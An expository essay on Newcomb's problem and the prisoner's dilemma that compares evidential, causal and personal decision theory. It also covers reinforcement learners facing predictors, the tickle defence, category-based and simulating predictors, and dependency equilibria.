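As Sjölander defines them, EDT and CDT both maximise averages over the population, so they can give bad advice to people who differ from the average. Suppose that 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% better off abstaining. If CDT's followers know only these figures, they all smoke, and 30% of them choose badly. Sjölander therefore proposes personal decision theory, on which agents choose the act with the highest expected payoff for themselves. Everyone would then choose well if they judged their own case correctly.

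Two theorems generalise the example. They assume that agents' subjective models are correct in the respects their theory requires, and that a decision theory affects the payoff only through the act it selects. CDT then does at least as well as any rule, including EDT, that prescribes the same act for everybody, and personal decision theory does at least as well as any rule. Both results apply to the smoking lesion, where nobody's decision theory affects their genes. Greene reaches a similar conclusion about this case, because changing people's theories would change only how much pleasure they get from smoking.

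In Newcomb's problem, the assumption about payoffs fails whenever there is an arrow from D to F, because the decision theory also affects the payoff through the forecast. Personal decision theory recommends two-boxing, which gives each agent $1,000 more whatever the forecast was. It therefore earns as much as CDT, and both earn less than EDT when Δ exceeds 0.001. Sjölander introduces the result by writing that followers of "CDT or EDT" would two-box, but this is a slip. The equation that follows has CDT and personal decision theory, and its proof is correct.

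The claim that CDT and personal decision theory earn the same further assumes that rules which dictate the same act to everyone also lead to the same forecasts. Sjölander notes that this assumption could fail if followers of CDT were harder to predict than followers of personal decision theory. The assumption of correct models is also very demanding for personal decision theory, because agents who knew exactly what they would receive from each act would know whether the opaque box was full, which the story rules out. This doesn't change the advice, since they would take both boxes either way.

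### Rules that randomise

An appendix to Sjölander's paper considers rules that two-box with some probability t. Let r(t) be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing for people who follow such a rule. The mean payoff is then

K × t + M × (1 − r(t)).

Raising t slightly brings in more of the $1,000 prizes but may also leave more of the opaque boxes empty. Always two-boxing is best if the slope of r is below K/M everywhere, and always one-boxing is best if it is above K/M everywhere. Otherwise, the appendix recommends the t at which the slope equals K/M.

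This last step works only if r is convex, so that its slope rises with t. For example, if r(t) = t², the slope equals 0.001 at t = 0.0005. Two-boxing once in 2,000 games then earns an average of 25 cents more per game than never two-boxing. But if r(t) = 2t − t², the slope falls as t rises and equals 0.001 at t = 0.9995. The mean payoff there is $999.75, the lowest of any rule. The best rule is never to two-box, which earns $1,000,000 per game.

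Randomising would be worth more against a predictor who forecasts whichever act is more likely. An agent who two-boxes 49% of the time would always find the box full and earn $1,000,490 on average. Nozick's stipulation that randomisers find the box empty removes this opportunity.

### Learning from repeated play

An agent could also learn by trial and error which choice pays better, but repeated play can change the problem. If the predictor's forecast for each game is the agent's choice in the previous one, one-boxing costs $1,000 in the current game and brings $1,000,000 in the next, so CDT recommends it in every game but the last. Neal excludes such cases by requiring that participants have no motive to influence later forecasts. Chloe, in Gallow's dialogue, says that she would rethink two-boxing if her choices affected later forecasts. If choices don't affect later forecasts, the predictor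 could have made every forecast before the first game, and one-boxing would not have added any money to the boxes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers an agent who repeats choices that have been followed by high rewards in similar problems. If the forecast matches each individual choice 90% of the time, the agent's average winnings from each option will come close to EDT's expected values, so the agent will one-box. The agent needs no view about what a different choice would have earned, which no record could show.

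The result is different if the predictor forecasts the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent picks each act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies this case for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In one example, a self-driving car runs a trial by choosing at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers do not know which style it has picked, so they behave the same either way, and the trial measures the effect of careful driving under that behaviour. If the car becomes known for always driving carefully, however, other drivers start to cut in front of it. The trial could not reveal this drawback of a careful policy.

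In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, whichever act the program then draws. One-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. The policy as a whole pays

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest, at 10, when the program always one-boxes. But at any given p, the program finds that two-boxing pays 5 more. If it responds by two-boxing more often, p falls and so does its average reward, down to 5 when it always two-boxes.

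Bell and colleagues study programs that estimate the value of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a program settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, then every act it still takes must be the best one available, given the policy. They call such a policy strongly ratifiable. Always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy in their version of Newcomb's problem, so these programs cannot settle on one-boxing, even though it would earn them twice as much.

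The accuracy of the estimates matters because old records can favour one-boxing even when two-boxing pays more. Suppose the program plays 1,000 games with p = 0.9 and then 1,000 with p = 0.1. Within each set, two-boxing pays 5 more. In the pooled records, however, the box is full in 82% of the one-boxing games and 18% of the two-boxing games, because most of the one-boxing took place while the predictor was filling most of the boxes. One-boxing therefore averages 8.2 and two-boxing 6.8. A program that relied on the pooled averages would favour one-boxing for a while, but once it settled on a policy, newer games would outweigh the old ones.

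The result may not apply to a program that stops exploring. Bell and colleagues show that its estimates then need to be accurate only for the acts it keeps taking, so it could settle on always one-boxing. It would then earn 10 per game because it never learns that two-boxing would earn 15. In other problems, learning may never settle. Suppose Death predicts a program's policy and waits in whichever of two cities the program is more likely to visit. If both cities are equally pleasant, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to visit each half the time. A program that nearly always picks the act with the higher estimate can't settle on that policy.

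Whether a learner one-boxes therefore depends on what the predictor forecasts and on what the learner evaluates. In a footnote, Bell and colleagues point out that a predictor who foresees each act with fixed accuracy creates an ordinary learning problem, in which the usual methods would learn to one-box. Against a predictor of policies, a program could learn to one-box by estimating the value of whole policies, since that value, 5 + 5p, rises with p. The choice between evaluating acts and evaluating policies is much like Greene's choice between varying acts and varying theories.

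### An agent that compares policies

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates policies directly. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents that cannot assign a probability to every possibility. Such an agent keeps a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff across them.

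In their Newcomb experiment, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which one-boxes with probability p, and forecasts one-boxing with probability

p × (2q − 1) + (1 − q),

where q is the predictor's accuracy. The agent calculates the expected payoff for a range of values of p, picks the best one and draws its act from that policy. When q = 0.9, always one-boxing is worth $9 and always two-boxing $2. One-boxing is the better policy when q is above 0.55 and two-boxing when it is below, while at exactly 0.55 every policy earns the same. The gap rule gives the same threshold, since 2q − 1 exceeds 1/10 when q is above 0.55. Averaged over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the best available reward.

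This experiment did not test learning, because the agent starts with the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Aryal and colleagues write that "there is nothing to be learned". The agent's success also doesn't seem to depend on infra-Bayesian reasoning. When the accuracy is known, there is no uncertainty over which to take a worst case, so the calculation is an ordinary expected value. Any agent that applied the same formula to whole policies would do equally well.

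Aryal and colleagues say their agent outperforms agents that use classical decision theories, but in Newcomb's problem they compare its results only with the calculated optimum. They argue that CDT would lose the larger prize by two-boxing, and that EDT would one-box for the wrong reason. An EDT agent would earn the same as theirs at every accuracy above 0.55, so the winnings in this experiment could not show which agent had the better reason.

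## Does the dependence survive what the agent knows about themselves and the predictor?

One-boxers who follow EDT rely on the predictor's record with other people. But agents also know much about themselves, such as what they have studied and which option tempts them, and EDT requires them to take all of it into account. If this knowledge already reveals the forecast, the choice provides no further evidence about it, and EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. The two theories disagree only while the agent is unaware of some factor that links the choice to the forecast.

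### Frequencies and the agent's own probabilities

Neal sets two conditions on the predictor's accuracy. One concerns frequencies: the predictor has been right about a share q of one-boxers and the same share of two-boxers. The other concerns the agent's own probabilities. If B is everything the agent knows before choosing, then

P(F = 1 | A = 1, B) = P(F = 2 | A = 2, B) = q.

Given the agent's choice, nothing else the agent knows makes the forecast more or less likely to be right. This other knowledge, B, includes private facts, such as having hated a decision theory course, and the state of the agent's deliberations, such as an early leaning towards one box. Ellery Eells drew a similar distinction between beliefs about a randomly selected participant and beliefs about the person who is deciding, and only the latter should guide the decision.

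The condition is easier to satisfy when the predictor is very accurate. If the predictor is wrong about 10% of people, an agent with an unusual history may suspect that they are one of them. That is harder to believe if the predictor is wrong about only 0.01%.

EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the gap in the agent's own probabilities, P(F = 1 | A = 1, B) − P(F = 1 | A = 2, B), exceeds 0.001. EDT can therefore recommend one-boxing even to an agent who has good reason to doubt that the predictor's usual accuracy applies to them.

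### The philosophy student

*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) presents Newcomb's problem as a game show. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed two contestants. The first, a single parent of three, takes only the opaque box and wins $1,000,000. The second is a graduate student in philosophy whose classmates have just scoffed at the first contestant for leaving $1,000 behind. She says that Cassandra asked her only about her studies. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000.

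Neal points out that the student chose well by the standards of both EDT and CDT, although the scene seems to make fun of two-boxers. She knows what Cassandra asked and how philosophy students tend to choose, so before she decides, she can infer that the box is empty. Suppose she is 99% sure that it is empty whichever choice she makes, so that Cassandra's success with contestants in general no longer matters to her decision. One-boxing then has an expected value of $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes.

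Neal tries to repair the example by imagining a student who has just left a career in military intelligence and knows nothing about how philosophy students choose. If she considers herself typical of them, her own choice is evidence of what most of them do, and so of what Cassandra forecast. But she may think her background makes her unusual. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being skilled at predicting former intelligence officers.

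### The tickle defence

The student learned the forecast from the predictor's method, but an agent might also learn it by introspection. In the graph with a common cause, the agent's earlier state screens off the choice from the forecast, so an agent who knows that state learns nothing more about the forecast by choosing. Eells argued that a rational agent will know enough about that state for this to hold, because the common cause affects the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent can be aware of those.

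This argument is called the tickle defence of EDT. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that the name refers to the noticeable "tickle" of desire that the gene in the smoking lesion problem would produce. People who feel the desire already have evidence that they carry the gene, and smoking gives them no further evidence.

We can apply the defence to the earlier story of one-boxing and two-boxing types, where the predictor always recognises an agent's type and 90% of each type act true to it. EDT's values depend on whether the agent knows their own type:

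| What the agent knows | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about their type | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| They are a one-boxing type | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| They are a two-boxing type | $0 | $1,000 |

An agent who knows their type should two-box under EDT, whichever type it is. EDT thus reaches CDT's recommendation without using any causal concepts.

However, the agent needs to be almost certain. Suppose a pull towards one-boxing makes an agent 99% sure that they are a one-boxing type, and tells them nothing else about what they will do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a full box is

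- (0.99 × 0.9) / (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.999 if they one-box;
- (0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.917 if they two-box.

The gap is still 0.082, so EDT recommends one-boxing. The gap falls below 0.001 only when the agent is about 99.99% sure of their type, and feelings are rarely that reliable a guide to what a brain scan would show.

The common cause may also influence the choice in a way the agent can't feel. Everyone in Newcomb's problem wants the money and has the same information about the game. Neal infers that people choose differently because they use different decision rules, or because some apply the same rule better than others. Agents may not know where their reasoning will lead until they finish it. The philosopher Arif Ahmed makes the same point about two people who share a process of deliberation, each of whom can find out where it ends only by deciding.

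Eells argued that a common cause could not affect which rule a rational agent uses, because all rational agents use the correct one. His argument requires every player to have worked out which rule is correct, a question careful people have disagreed about for decades. If they all had, the predictor's task would be trivial, because they would all choose alike.

If all agents could identify their type and followed EDT, they would all two-box. The predictor would still forecast one-boxing for half of them and be wrong about that half. A predictor who is right about 90% of introspective EDT followers must therefore be using something they cannot detect in themselves.

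The tickle defence succeeds when agents can detect the common cause, but those agents don't face the problem that was supposed to separate the theories. Ahmed and Neal both draw this conclusion about the smoking case. Neal also doubts that the defence explains why nearly everyone thinks smoking is fine in that case, and suspects that people reason causally and only think of the tickle afterwards.

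### Jeffrey's doubts

Richard Jeffrey, whose formula gave rise to EDT, came to doubt that people in Newcomb's problem are making a decision. In the book chapter *Decision*, he describes Newcomb problems as cases in which you see your acts as mere symptoms of conditions that you would promote or prevent if you could. He suggests that the difference between an act that promotes a condition and one that is only a symptom of it shows in how your probabilities change.

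Suppose an agent in the running example goes from being 50% sure to 99% sure that they will one-box. If they keep P(F = 1 | A = 1) at 0.9 and P(F = 1 | A = 2) at 0.1, their probability of a full box rises from 0.5 to 0.892, as if making up their mind had helped to fill it. If they think they can't influence the contents, they may instead keep that probability at 0.5, but then P(F = 1 | A = 1) has to fall to about 0.5. An agent who sees the choice as a mere symptom may therefore lose the correlation while deciding.

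According to Slezak's *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), Jeffrey went further in 2004, renouncing his earlier view that Newcomb problems are genuine decision problems and comparing them to Escher's staircase, which seems to climb forever but leads back to where it started. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce reports Jeffrey's argument that agents in these problems have too much evidence about the correlation between acts and states to regard their choices as free. Joyce replies that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts, which seems right for the running example. A one-boxing type who learns that 90% of their type one-box can still be certain of two-boxing, because they have just decided to do it.

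Slezak argues, more radically, that neither choice is right because the problem is incoherent. The usual graph separates the brain state that the predictor scanned from the decision. If the predictor scanned an earlier state, the agent could still decide differently, and a reliable predictor would have allowed for that. If the relevant state is the decision itself, it comes too late to cause the prediction. Slezak concludes that the agent is really playing against themselves.

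This argument has some force against an infallible predictor. But a predictor who is right 90% of the time can rely on an earlier state that makes one choice much more likely, without scanning the decision itself. The predictor is wrong about the 10% of people who make the less likely choice.

### A predictor who uses categories

Neal answers the charge that Newcomb's problem is impossible, or mere science fiction, by describing how someone with plenty of money and few scruples could create one:

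1. Sort people into categories using ordinary facts. Four yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain volume above 1,300 cm³, give 16 categories. The facts need not influence the choice. Height could help simply because it is a clue to a person's sex.
2. Sample the population to find the size of each category.
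3. Find out how often people in each category one-box. Surveys are unreliable because people may act differently when the money is real. The predictor therefore tells a sample of people that they face a predictor of a certain accuracy, say 0.7, and bribes others to vouch for it.
4. Work out the best accuracy that these rates allow. If it doesn't match the claim, repeat step 3 with a new sample and a different claim.
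5. Once they match, run the real game, in which the stated accuracy is true.

Step 4 requires some algebra. Let category i make up a share wᵢ of the population, let rᵢ be the proportion of its members who one-box, and let gᵢ be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for one of them. The accuracy is q for both kinds of chooser when

Σ wᵢrᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢrᵢ = Σ wᵢ(1 − rᵢ)(1 − gᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(1 − rᵢ) = q.

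Suppose three categories make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, and 80%, 10% and 70% of their members, respectively, one-box. The best policy is to forecast one-boxing for everyone in the first category, nobody in the second and a random 63% of the third, which gives an accuracy of 0.707. The earlier example with two categories reached 0.77.

More detailed categories would allow better forecasts, but 20 yes-or-no facts define over a million categories, too many to study one by one. The predictor could instead use a statistical model to estimate each person's probability of one-boxing, then group people with similar estimates.

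Neal is almost certain that this method could achieve an accuracy well above 0.5005, since most kinds of behaviour vary between groups. That is plausible, but nobody has tried the method. The claimed accuracy might also never match the results, though Neal sees little reason to expect this. People told that the accuracy is 0.7 might be predictable only 65% of the time, people told 0.65 only 60%, and so on down to chance.

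### What should different agents believe?

What an agent should infer from their own choice depends on how much they know about the predictor's method. The earlier predictor with an accuracy of 0.77, for example, forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller of two categories, where one-boxing is more common, and for about 14% of the larger category.

An agent who knows this and also knows their own category learns nothing about the box's contents from choosing. The box is certainly full if they are in the smaller category and has a 14% chance of being full if they are in the larger. EDT recommends two-boxing in either case, as it did for the philosophy student.

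If the categories depend on something obscure, such as a gene variant, the agent may know the predictor's method but not their own category. One-boxing then raises the probability that the agent is in the smaller category from 20% to 73%, and two-boxing lowers it to 11%. The probability of a full box is 77% after one-boxing and 23% after two-boxing, so Neal's condition holds exactly and EDT recommends one-boxing.

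An agent may instead know their category but not how its members tend to choose. This is quite likely, since even experts have been badly wrong about it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalled first thinking that nearly everyone would two-box, so that a predictor could be about 90% accurate by always forecasting it. For such an agent, their own choice is a small piece of evidence about people like them. Neal calculates what they should believe about a predictor with an accuracy of 0.7 if they initially consider every one-boxing rate equally likely in each of two categories:

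| Sizes of the categories | Agent's category | Probability that the forecast is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | Either | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 80% and 20% | Larger | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 80% and 20% | Smaller | 0.63 | 0.26 |

When the categories are the same size, nothing distinguishes them, so it makes no difference whether an agent knows their own category. Members of a small category should be less confident that the predictor is right about them, because it can do badly with them and still reach an accuracy of 0.7 overall.

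Agents also know things that the predictor does not. Suppose the two categories are equal in size, but 20% of people have another trait that the predictor ignores. On similar assumptions, people with the trait should think the forecast has only a 0.56 probability of being right, while everyone else should put it at 0.73. Neal considers private knowledge the biggest threat to the condition. For example, an agent who thinks of an ingenious new argument for two-boxing may doubt that the predictor foresaw it. The predictor can reduce the problem by keeping the categories secret or by making them narrow enough that "unusual" traits are common within them.

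The agent's knowledge is a bigger threat to the condition than to the disagreement between EDT and CDT. In the most lopsided of Neal's examples, an agent in the smaller category starts out expecting most people to two-box, especially in the larger category. They should give the forecast a 0.77 probability of being right if they one-box but only 0.29 if they two-box. The condition clearly fails, but the box is still more likely to be full if they one-box (0.77) than if they two-box (0.71). EDT recommends one-boxing because the gap of 0.06 is far above the required 0.001. As in Hoang's model, the predictor only has to know slightly more about the choice than the agent does for EDT and CDT to disagree.

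### Agents who choose at random

Randomising can give an agent self-knowledge that removes the dependence. Suppose every agent uses a random device to choose, and half set it to one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. The predictor can't foresee a device's output but always knows its setting, and forecasts the likelier act. The forecasts are then right for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers.

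An agent who has chosen the 0.8 setting can work out that the forecast was one-boxing and that the box is full. The forecast is then certainly right if the device selects one box and certainly wrong if it selects both. Before using the device, the agent should still think that the forecast has a 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 chance of being right. Neal therefore considers a weaker condition for agents who randomise, which requires only this overall probability to equal q.

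Under the weaker condition, EDT and CDT no longer conflict. The box is full whatever the device selects, so the gap is zero and both theories recommend ignoring the device and taking both boxes. But a predictor who can identify people likely to ignore their device would not have put them in the 0.8 group.

An agent could also randomise without equipment, for example by one-boxing if the digits of their phone number have an even sum. This kind of randomising matters most in Newcomb insurance, a variant with a side bet on the prediction.

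### The impersonal problem

Neal argues that agents should two-box against a predictor who uses categories, even when EDT favors one-boxing. The argument relies on a simpler "impersonal" problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. The predictor fills every opaque box if most people in the population one-box, and leaves them all empty if most two-box. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 90% or 10%, but not which.

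Suppose an agent considers the two shares equally likely and sees themselves as typical. If they one-box, Bayes' rule gives the probability that most people one-box as

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If they two-box, it is 0.1. These are the probabilities of a full box in the running example, so EDT again values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. The actual winnings look very different:

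| Share who one-box | Opaque boxes | Each one-boxer gets | Each two-boxer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | All full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 10% | All empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers are $1,000 richer than one-boxers in either population, so one cannot object that two-boxing leaves them poorer. One-boxers expect to do better only because their choice is evidence that they live in the luckier population. The gap of 0.8 comes from pooling the two possible populations, and the gap within each is zero.

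Neal uses categories of people to extend this argument to the standard problem. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and bowling scores. A predictor correctly predicts the choices of 80% of the townspeople, and nobody else knows how. Any of these differences might link an agent's choice to the prediction. If the agent knew which link was at work and which category they belonged to, EDT and CDT would both recommend two-boxing, as they do for the philosophy student. Since this is true of every possible link, Neal concludes that the agent should two-box even without knowing which link it is.

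John Pollock similarly considered a predictor who uses a single gene. He argued that an agent who has taken a genetic test should two-box whatever the result, so they should also two-box without the test. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem, because the act is no longer a symptom of what is in the box once the test has been taken. Assuming that this change makes no practical difference amounts to assuming that EDT is false.

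Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it means accepting that an agent can be better off with less information. In the running example, an EDT agent who is going to learn their type expects $501,000, because they will two-box once they know it. If they don't learn it and one-box, they expect $900,000, so they would turn down the test even if it were free.

The impersonal problem is most persuasive against people who one-box because one-boxers end up rich, since one-boxers in that problem don't end up richer than their neighbours. It is less persuasive against people who trust conditional expectations, which are the same in both problems. In the standard problem, one-boxers also do better than two-boxers from the same population, so someone could reasonably two-box in the impersonal problem and one-box in the standard one.

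### Near-perfect prediction

Many people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal argues that statistics about categories of people could not produce an accuracy as high as 99.99%, because a choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. The predictor would have to measure the agent's brain in detail and simulate both their thoughts and the room where they deliberate. This is far beyond present technology, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person. An AI system on an ordinary computer would be easy to duplicate, but Neal treats that as a different problem.

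A predictor could also accurately predict the choices of philosophers who have published their answer to Newcomb's problem, by reading their work. But those philosophers could guess that the predictor had read it, so their choice would give them hardly any new evidence about the prediction.

Neal's case for one-boxing under CDT, as noted earlier, is that the agent may be the predictor's conscious simulation. Nothing tells the agent which they are, so they should give that possibility a probability of 0.5. Suppose that they want the real person to get the money in either case. Choosing one box instead of two has these effects:

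- If the agent is the real person, it loses $1,000.
- If the agent is the simulation, it makes the predictor fill the box, which gains the real person $1,000,000.

Under CDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $499,500 more than two-boxing (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000). Under EDT, the difference is $999,000 × q, or about $998,900 when q = 0.9999. EDT's figure is about twice as large because it also includes the effect of the matching choice that the other copy will probably make.

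If s is the agent's probability of being the simulation rather than the real person, CDT favours one-boxing when s × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − s) × $1,000, which is true for any s above about 0.001. Even someone who strongly doubts that a simulation could be conscious may therefore have to one-box. The result depends on the simulation caring about the real person. If it would not, CDT considers only the case in which the agent is real, and recommends two-boxing.

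This is arguably no longer Newcomb's problem, because the agent can't be sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal accepts that objection but says it would make Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor impossible. Either way, if Neal is right that such accuracy requires a conscious simulation, the appeal of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor is no evidence against CDT.

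Randomising can pay slightly in this setting. Suppose the predictor runs three independent simulations and goes by the majority, and that the real person and all three simulations one-box with probability p. The box is full with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, so the real person expects

$1,000,000 × [3p²(1 − p) + p³] + $1,000 × (1 − p).

The expected payoff is highest when p, the probability of one-boxing, is about 0.99983, where it is eight cents more than the $1,000,000 for always one-boxing. If only one of the three simulations two-boxes, the prediction is still one-boxing because it follows the majority. Neal uses this gain to argue that the real person and the simulations are separate agents who can choose differently, rather than one agent making a single choice.

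### The one-boxer's reply

Viger and colleagues defend one-boxing by arguing that a rational choice has to cohere with the agent's other beliefs, desires and habits of thought, so it isn't an isolated event at the end of the game. The same psychological make-up guided the interview, which makes it a common cause of the forecast and the choice. They compare the choice to the follow-through in a golf swing, which happens after the ball has gone, although a golfer who plans to stop at impact will hit the ball badly.

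The comparison gives agents a good reason to be committed one-boxers before the interview, but it is less helpful afterwards. A golfer who could hit the ball properly and then stop the swing would lose nothing by stopping, and an agent at the boxes can still take the second one.

Viger and colleagues also imagine a game in which the million is always in the opaque box, but opening the other box can release a trap door through which the million falls. Few people would risk that for $1,000, even if someone had set the trap in advance based on a prediction of their choice. But CDT would also advise against taking the $1,000 here, because one-boxing always wins the million, while two-boxing loses it if the trap is armed. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing does not protect the million, since the box may already be empty.

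A stronger reply addresses agents who think their own reasoning makes them an exception. Viger and colleagues describe someone who sincerely resolves to one-box, decides that Cassandra must have noticed, and switches to both boxes at the last moment. If Cassandra is reliable about such people, their earlier thinking contained signs of the switch, and the box is empty. The same is true of someone convinced by the case for two-boxing. As long as Neal's condition holds, every argument the agent has considered is part of B, and the forecast is still right with probability q. On this view, a two-boxer in the running example has to admit that, by their own estimate, they will probably leave with $1,000, and that they would expect a million if they found themselves taking one box.

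Two-boxers can agree with all of this and still deny that it is a reason to one-box. One of Viger and colleagues' own cases supports them. Suppose a contestant falls ill after the interview and a friend takes their place. Viger and colleagues agree that the friend should take both boxes, because Cassandra did not base her forecast on the friend. But the friend faces the same boxes with the same contents as the contestant would have, and either of them would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one.

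## What changes when both sides choose?

Newcomb's predictor has nothing to gain or lose from what the agent does, but in the prisoner's dilemma each player has a stake in the other's choice. Two players choose separately, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are alike, each one's choice is evidence of the other's, so EDT and CDT can disagree about what they should do.

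### Two Newcomb problems side by side

In Lewis's version, Ann and Bob each have a transparent box containing $1,000, and each can take or leave the money. If one of them leaves it, the other receives $1,000,000. Each player's payoffs are then the same as in Newcomb's problem, except that the other player's choice to leave the $1,000 replaces the prediction of one-boxing.

Lewis argues that the remaining differences are inessential. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided the million depends on some process whose outcome could be used to make one. One such process would be putting a replica of Ann in a replica of her situation, and the most readily available replica is Bob, another person in the same position. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side, in which each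 player serves as the other's predictor. Bob can be a poor replica, since EDT's threshold is still only 0.5005. Lewis would take the thousand in both problems. His answer to people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to learn from was that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, sets out and answers an objection that José Luis Bermúdez raised in 2013. Bermúdez argued that Ann can treat Bob as her predictor only if she is highly confident that he will act as she does. She then cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. A prisoner's dilemma needs all four outcomes, so Ann no longer believes she is in one.

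Badici replies that Lewis's argument doesn't require high confidence. If Ann thinks that Bob has a 51% chance of matching her choice, the two mismatched outcomes still have a combined probability of 49%. The objection is stronger when the players are near-perfect replicas, but a near-perfect predictor also removes two of the four outcomes from Newcomb's problem.

Bermúdez later added that the prisoner's dilemma is a strategic problem, in which each player must consider what the other wants, whereas the predictor has no preferences about the outcome. Badici answers that a predictor who is trying to be right prefers the outcomes in which forecast and choice match. Neal considers this a dispute about terminology that doesn't affect what the players should do. That seems right, since EDT and CDT need only Ann's probabilities and payoffs. But Bob's preferences affect what those probabilities should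 be, because he has his own reason to defect, while the predictor's only reason to leave the box empty is a forecast of two-boxing.

### How alike do the players have to be?

Let A be Ann's action and B be Bob's, each with value 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. (B no longer stands for an agent's background knowledge.) Lewis's payoffs make the required similarity very low, so here is a more typical set, with Ann's payoff first in each cell:

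| | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A = 2 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let q be the probability that Bob's action matches Ann's, given hers, and suppose it is the same for both of her actions. Her conditional expected payoffs are

- 3 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q for cooperating;
- 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q for defecting.

EDT recommends cooperating when 3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7 (about 0.714). At q = 0.8, for example, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. CDT uses the same probability of Bob's cooperating, c, for both of Ann's actions. Cooperating is then worth 3c and defecting 1 + 4c, so defecting is always better by 1 + c.

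In this game the gap alone doesn't determine what EDT recommends, because Ann gains 2 by defecting if Bob cooperates but only 1 if he defects. Suppose Bob cooperates with probability 0.9 if Ann does and 0.5 if she doesn't. The gap is 0.4, and EDT recommends defecting, with an expected payoff of 3 against 2.7 for cooperating. If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, the gap is again 0.4, but EDT recommends cooperating, with an expected payoff of 1.5 against 1.4 for defecting.

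It also isn't enough for Ann to be confident that she and Bob will do the same thing. If each cooperates with probability 0.99, independently of the other, their actions match 98% of the time. But Bob is just as likely to cooperate if Ann defects as if she cooperates, so she should defect under both theories. Badici reports that J. Howard Sobel used a case of this kind in 1985 to argue that not every prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Badici replies that Lewis meant players who reason alike, not just players who will probably act alike.

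### Equilibria with dependent actions

EDT's calculation takes Ann's beliefs about Bob as given. But Bob is making the same calculation about Ann, and their beliefs have to be consistent. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, where neither player has a reason to change their action. In a Nash equilibrium, the players' actions are statistically independent, and each player's action is best given the probabilities of the other's actions. Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

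Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, drops the assumption of independence. In a dependency equilibrium, every action that a player might perform maximises that player's conditional expected payoff. If u(a, b) is Ann's payoff, the condition for her is

Σ P(B = b | A = a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(B = b | A = a′) × u(a′, b),

summed over Bob's actions, for every action a with positive probability and every alternative a′. Bob must meet the corresponding condition.

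If both players are certain to cooperate, P(A = 2) is zero and P(B | A = 2) is undefined. Spohn would rather solve this by treating conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek does, but adopts a method more familiar to game theorists. His official definition is that a joint distribution P is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence of distributions such that

1. every distribution in the sequence gives all combinations of actions a positive probability;
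2. the sequence converges to P;
3. the inequality above holds for both players when each side is replaced by its limit along the sequence.

Joint cooperation meets this definition, as a sequence of probability distributions indexed by r = 3, 4, 5 and so on shows. In each distribution, joint defection has probability 1/r, each mismatched outcome has probability 1/r², and joint cooperation has the rest. At r = 100, a player who defects has a 99% chance of meeting a defector, so defecting is worth about 1.04 and cooperating almost exactly 3. As r grows, the probability of joint cooperation approaches 1, the value of defecting approaches 1, and the value of cooperating approaches 3.

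*Elliptic curves in game theory* (Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal, 2025) states the result for every prisoner's dilemma. The sequence in its proof fails for the second player, whose expected payoff from defecting tends to 5 instead of 1 in this example. But the sequence above works for any payoffs with the same ranking.

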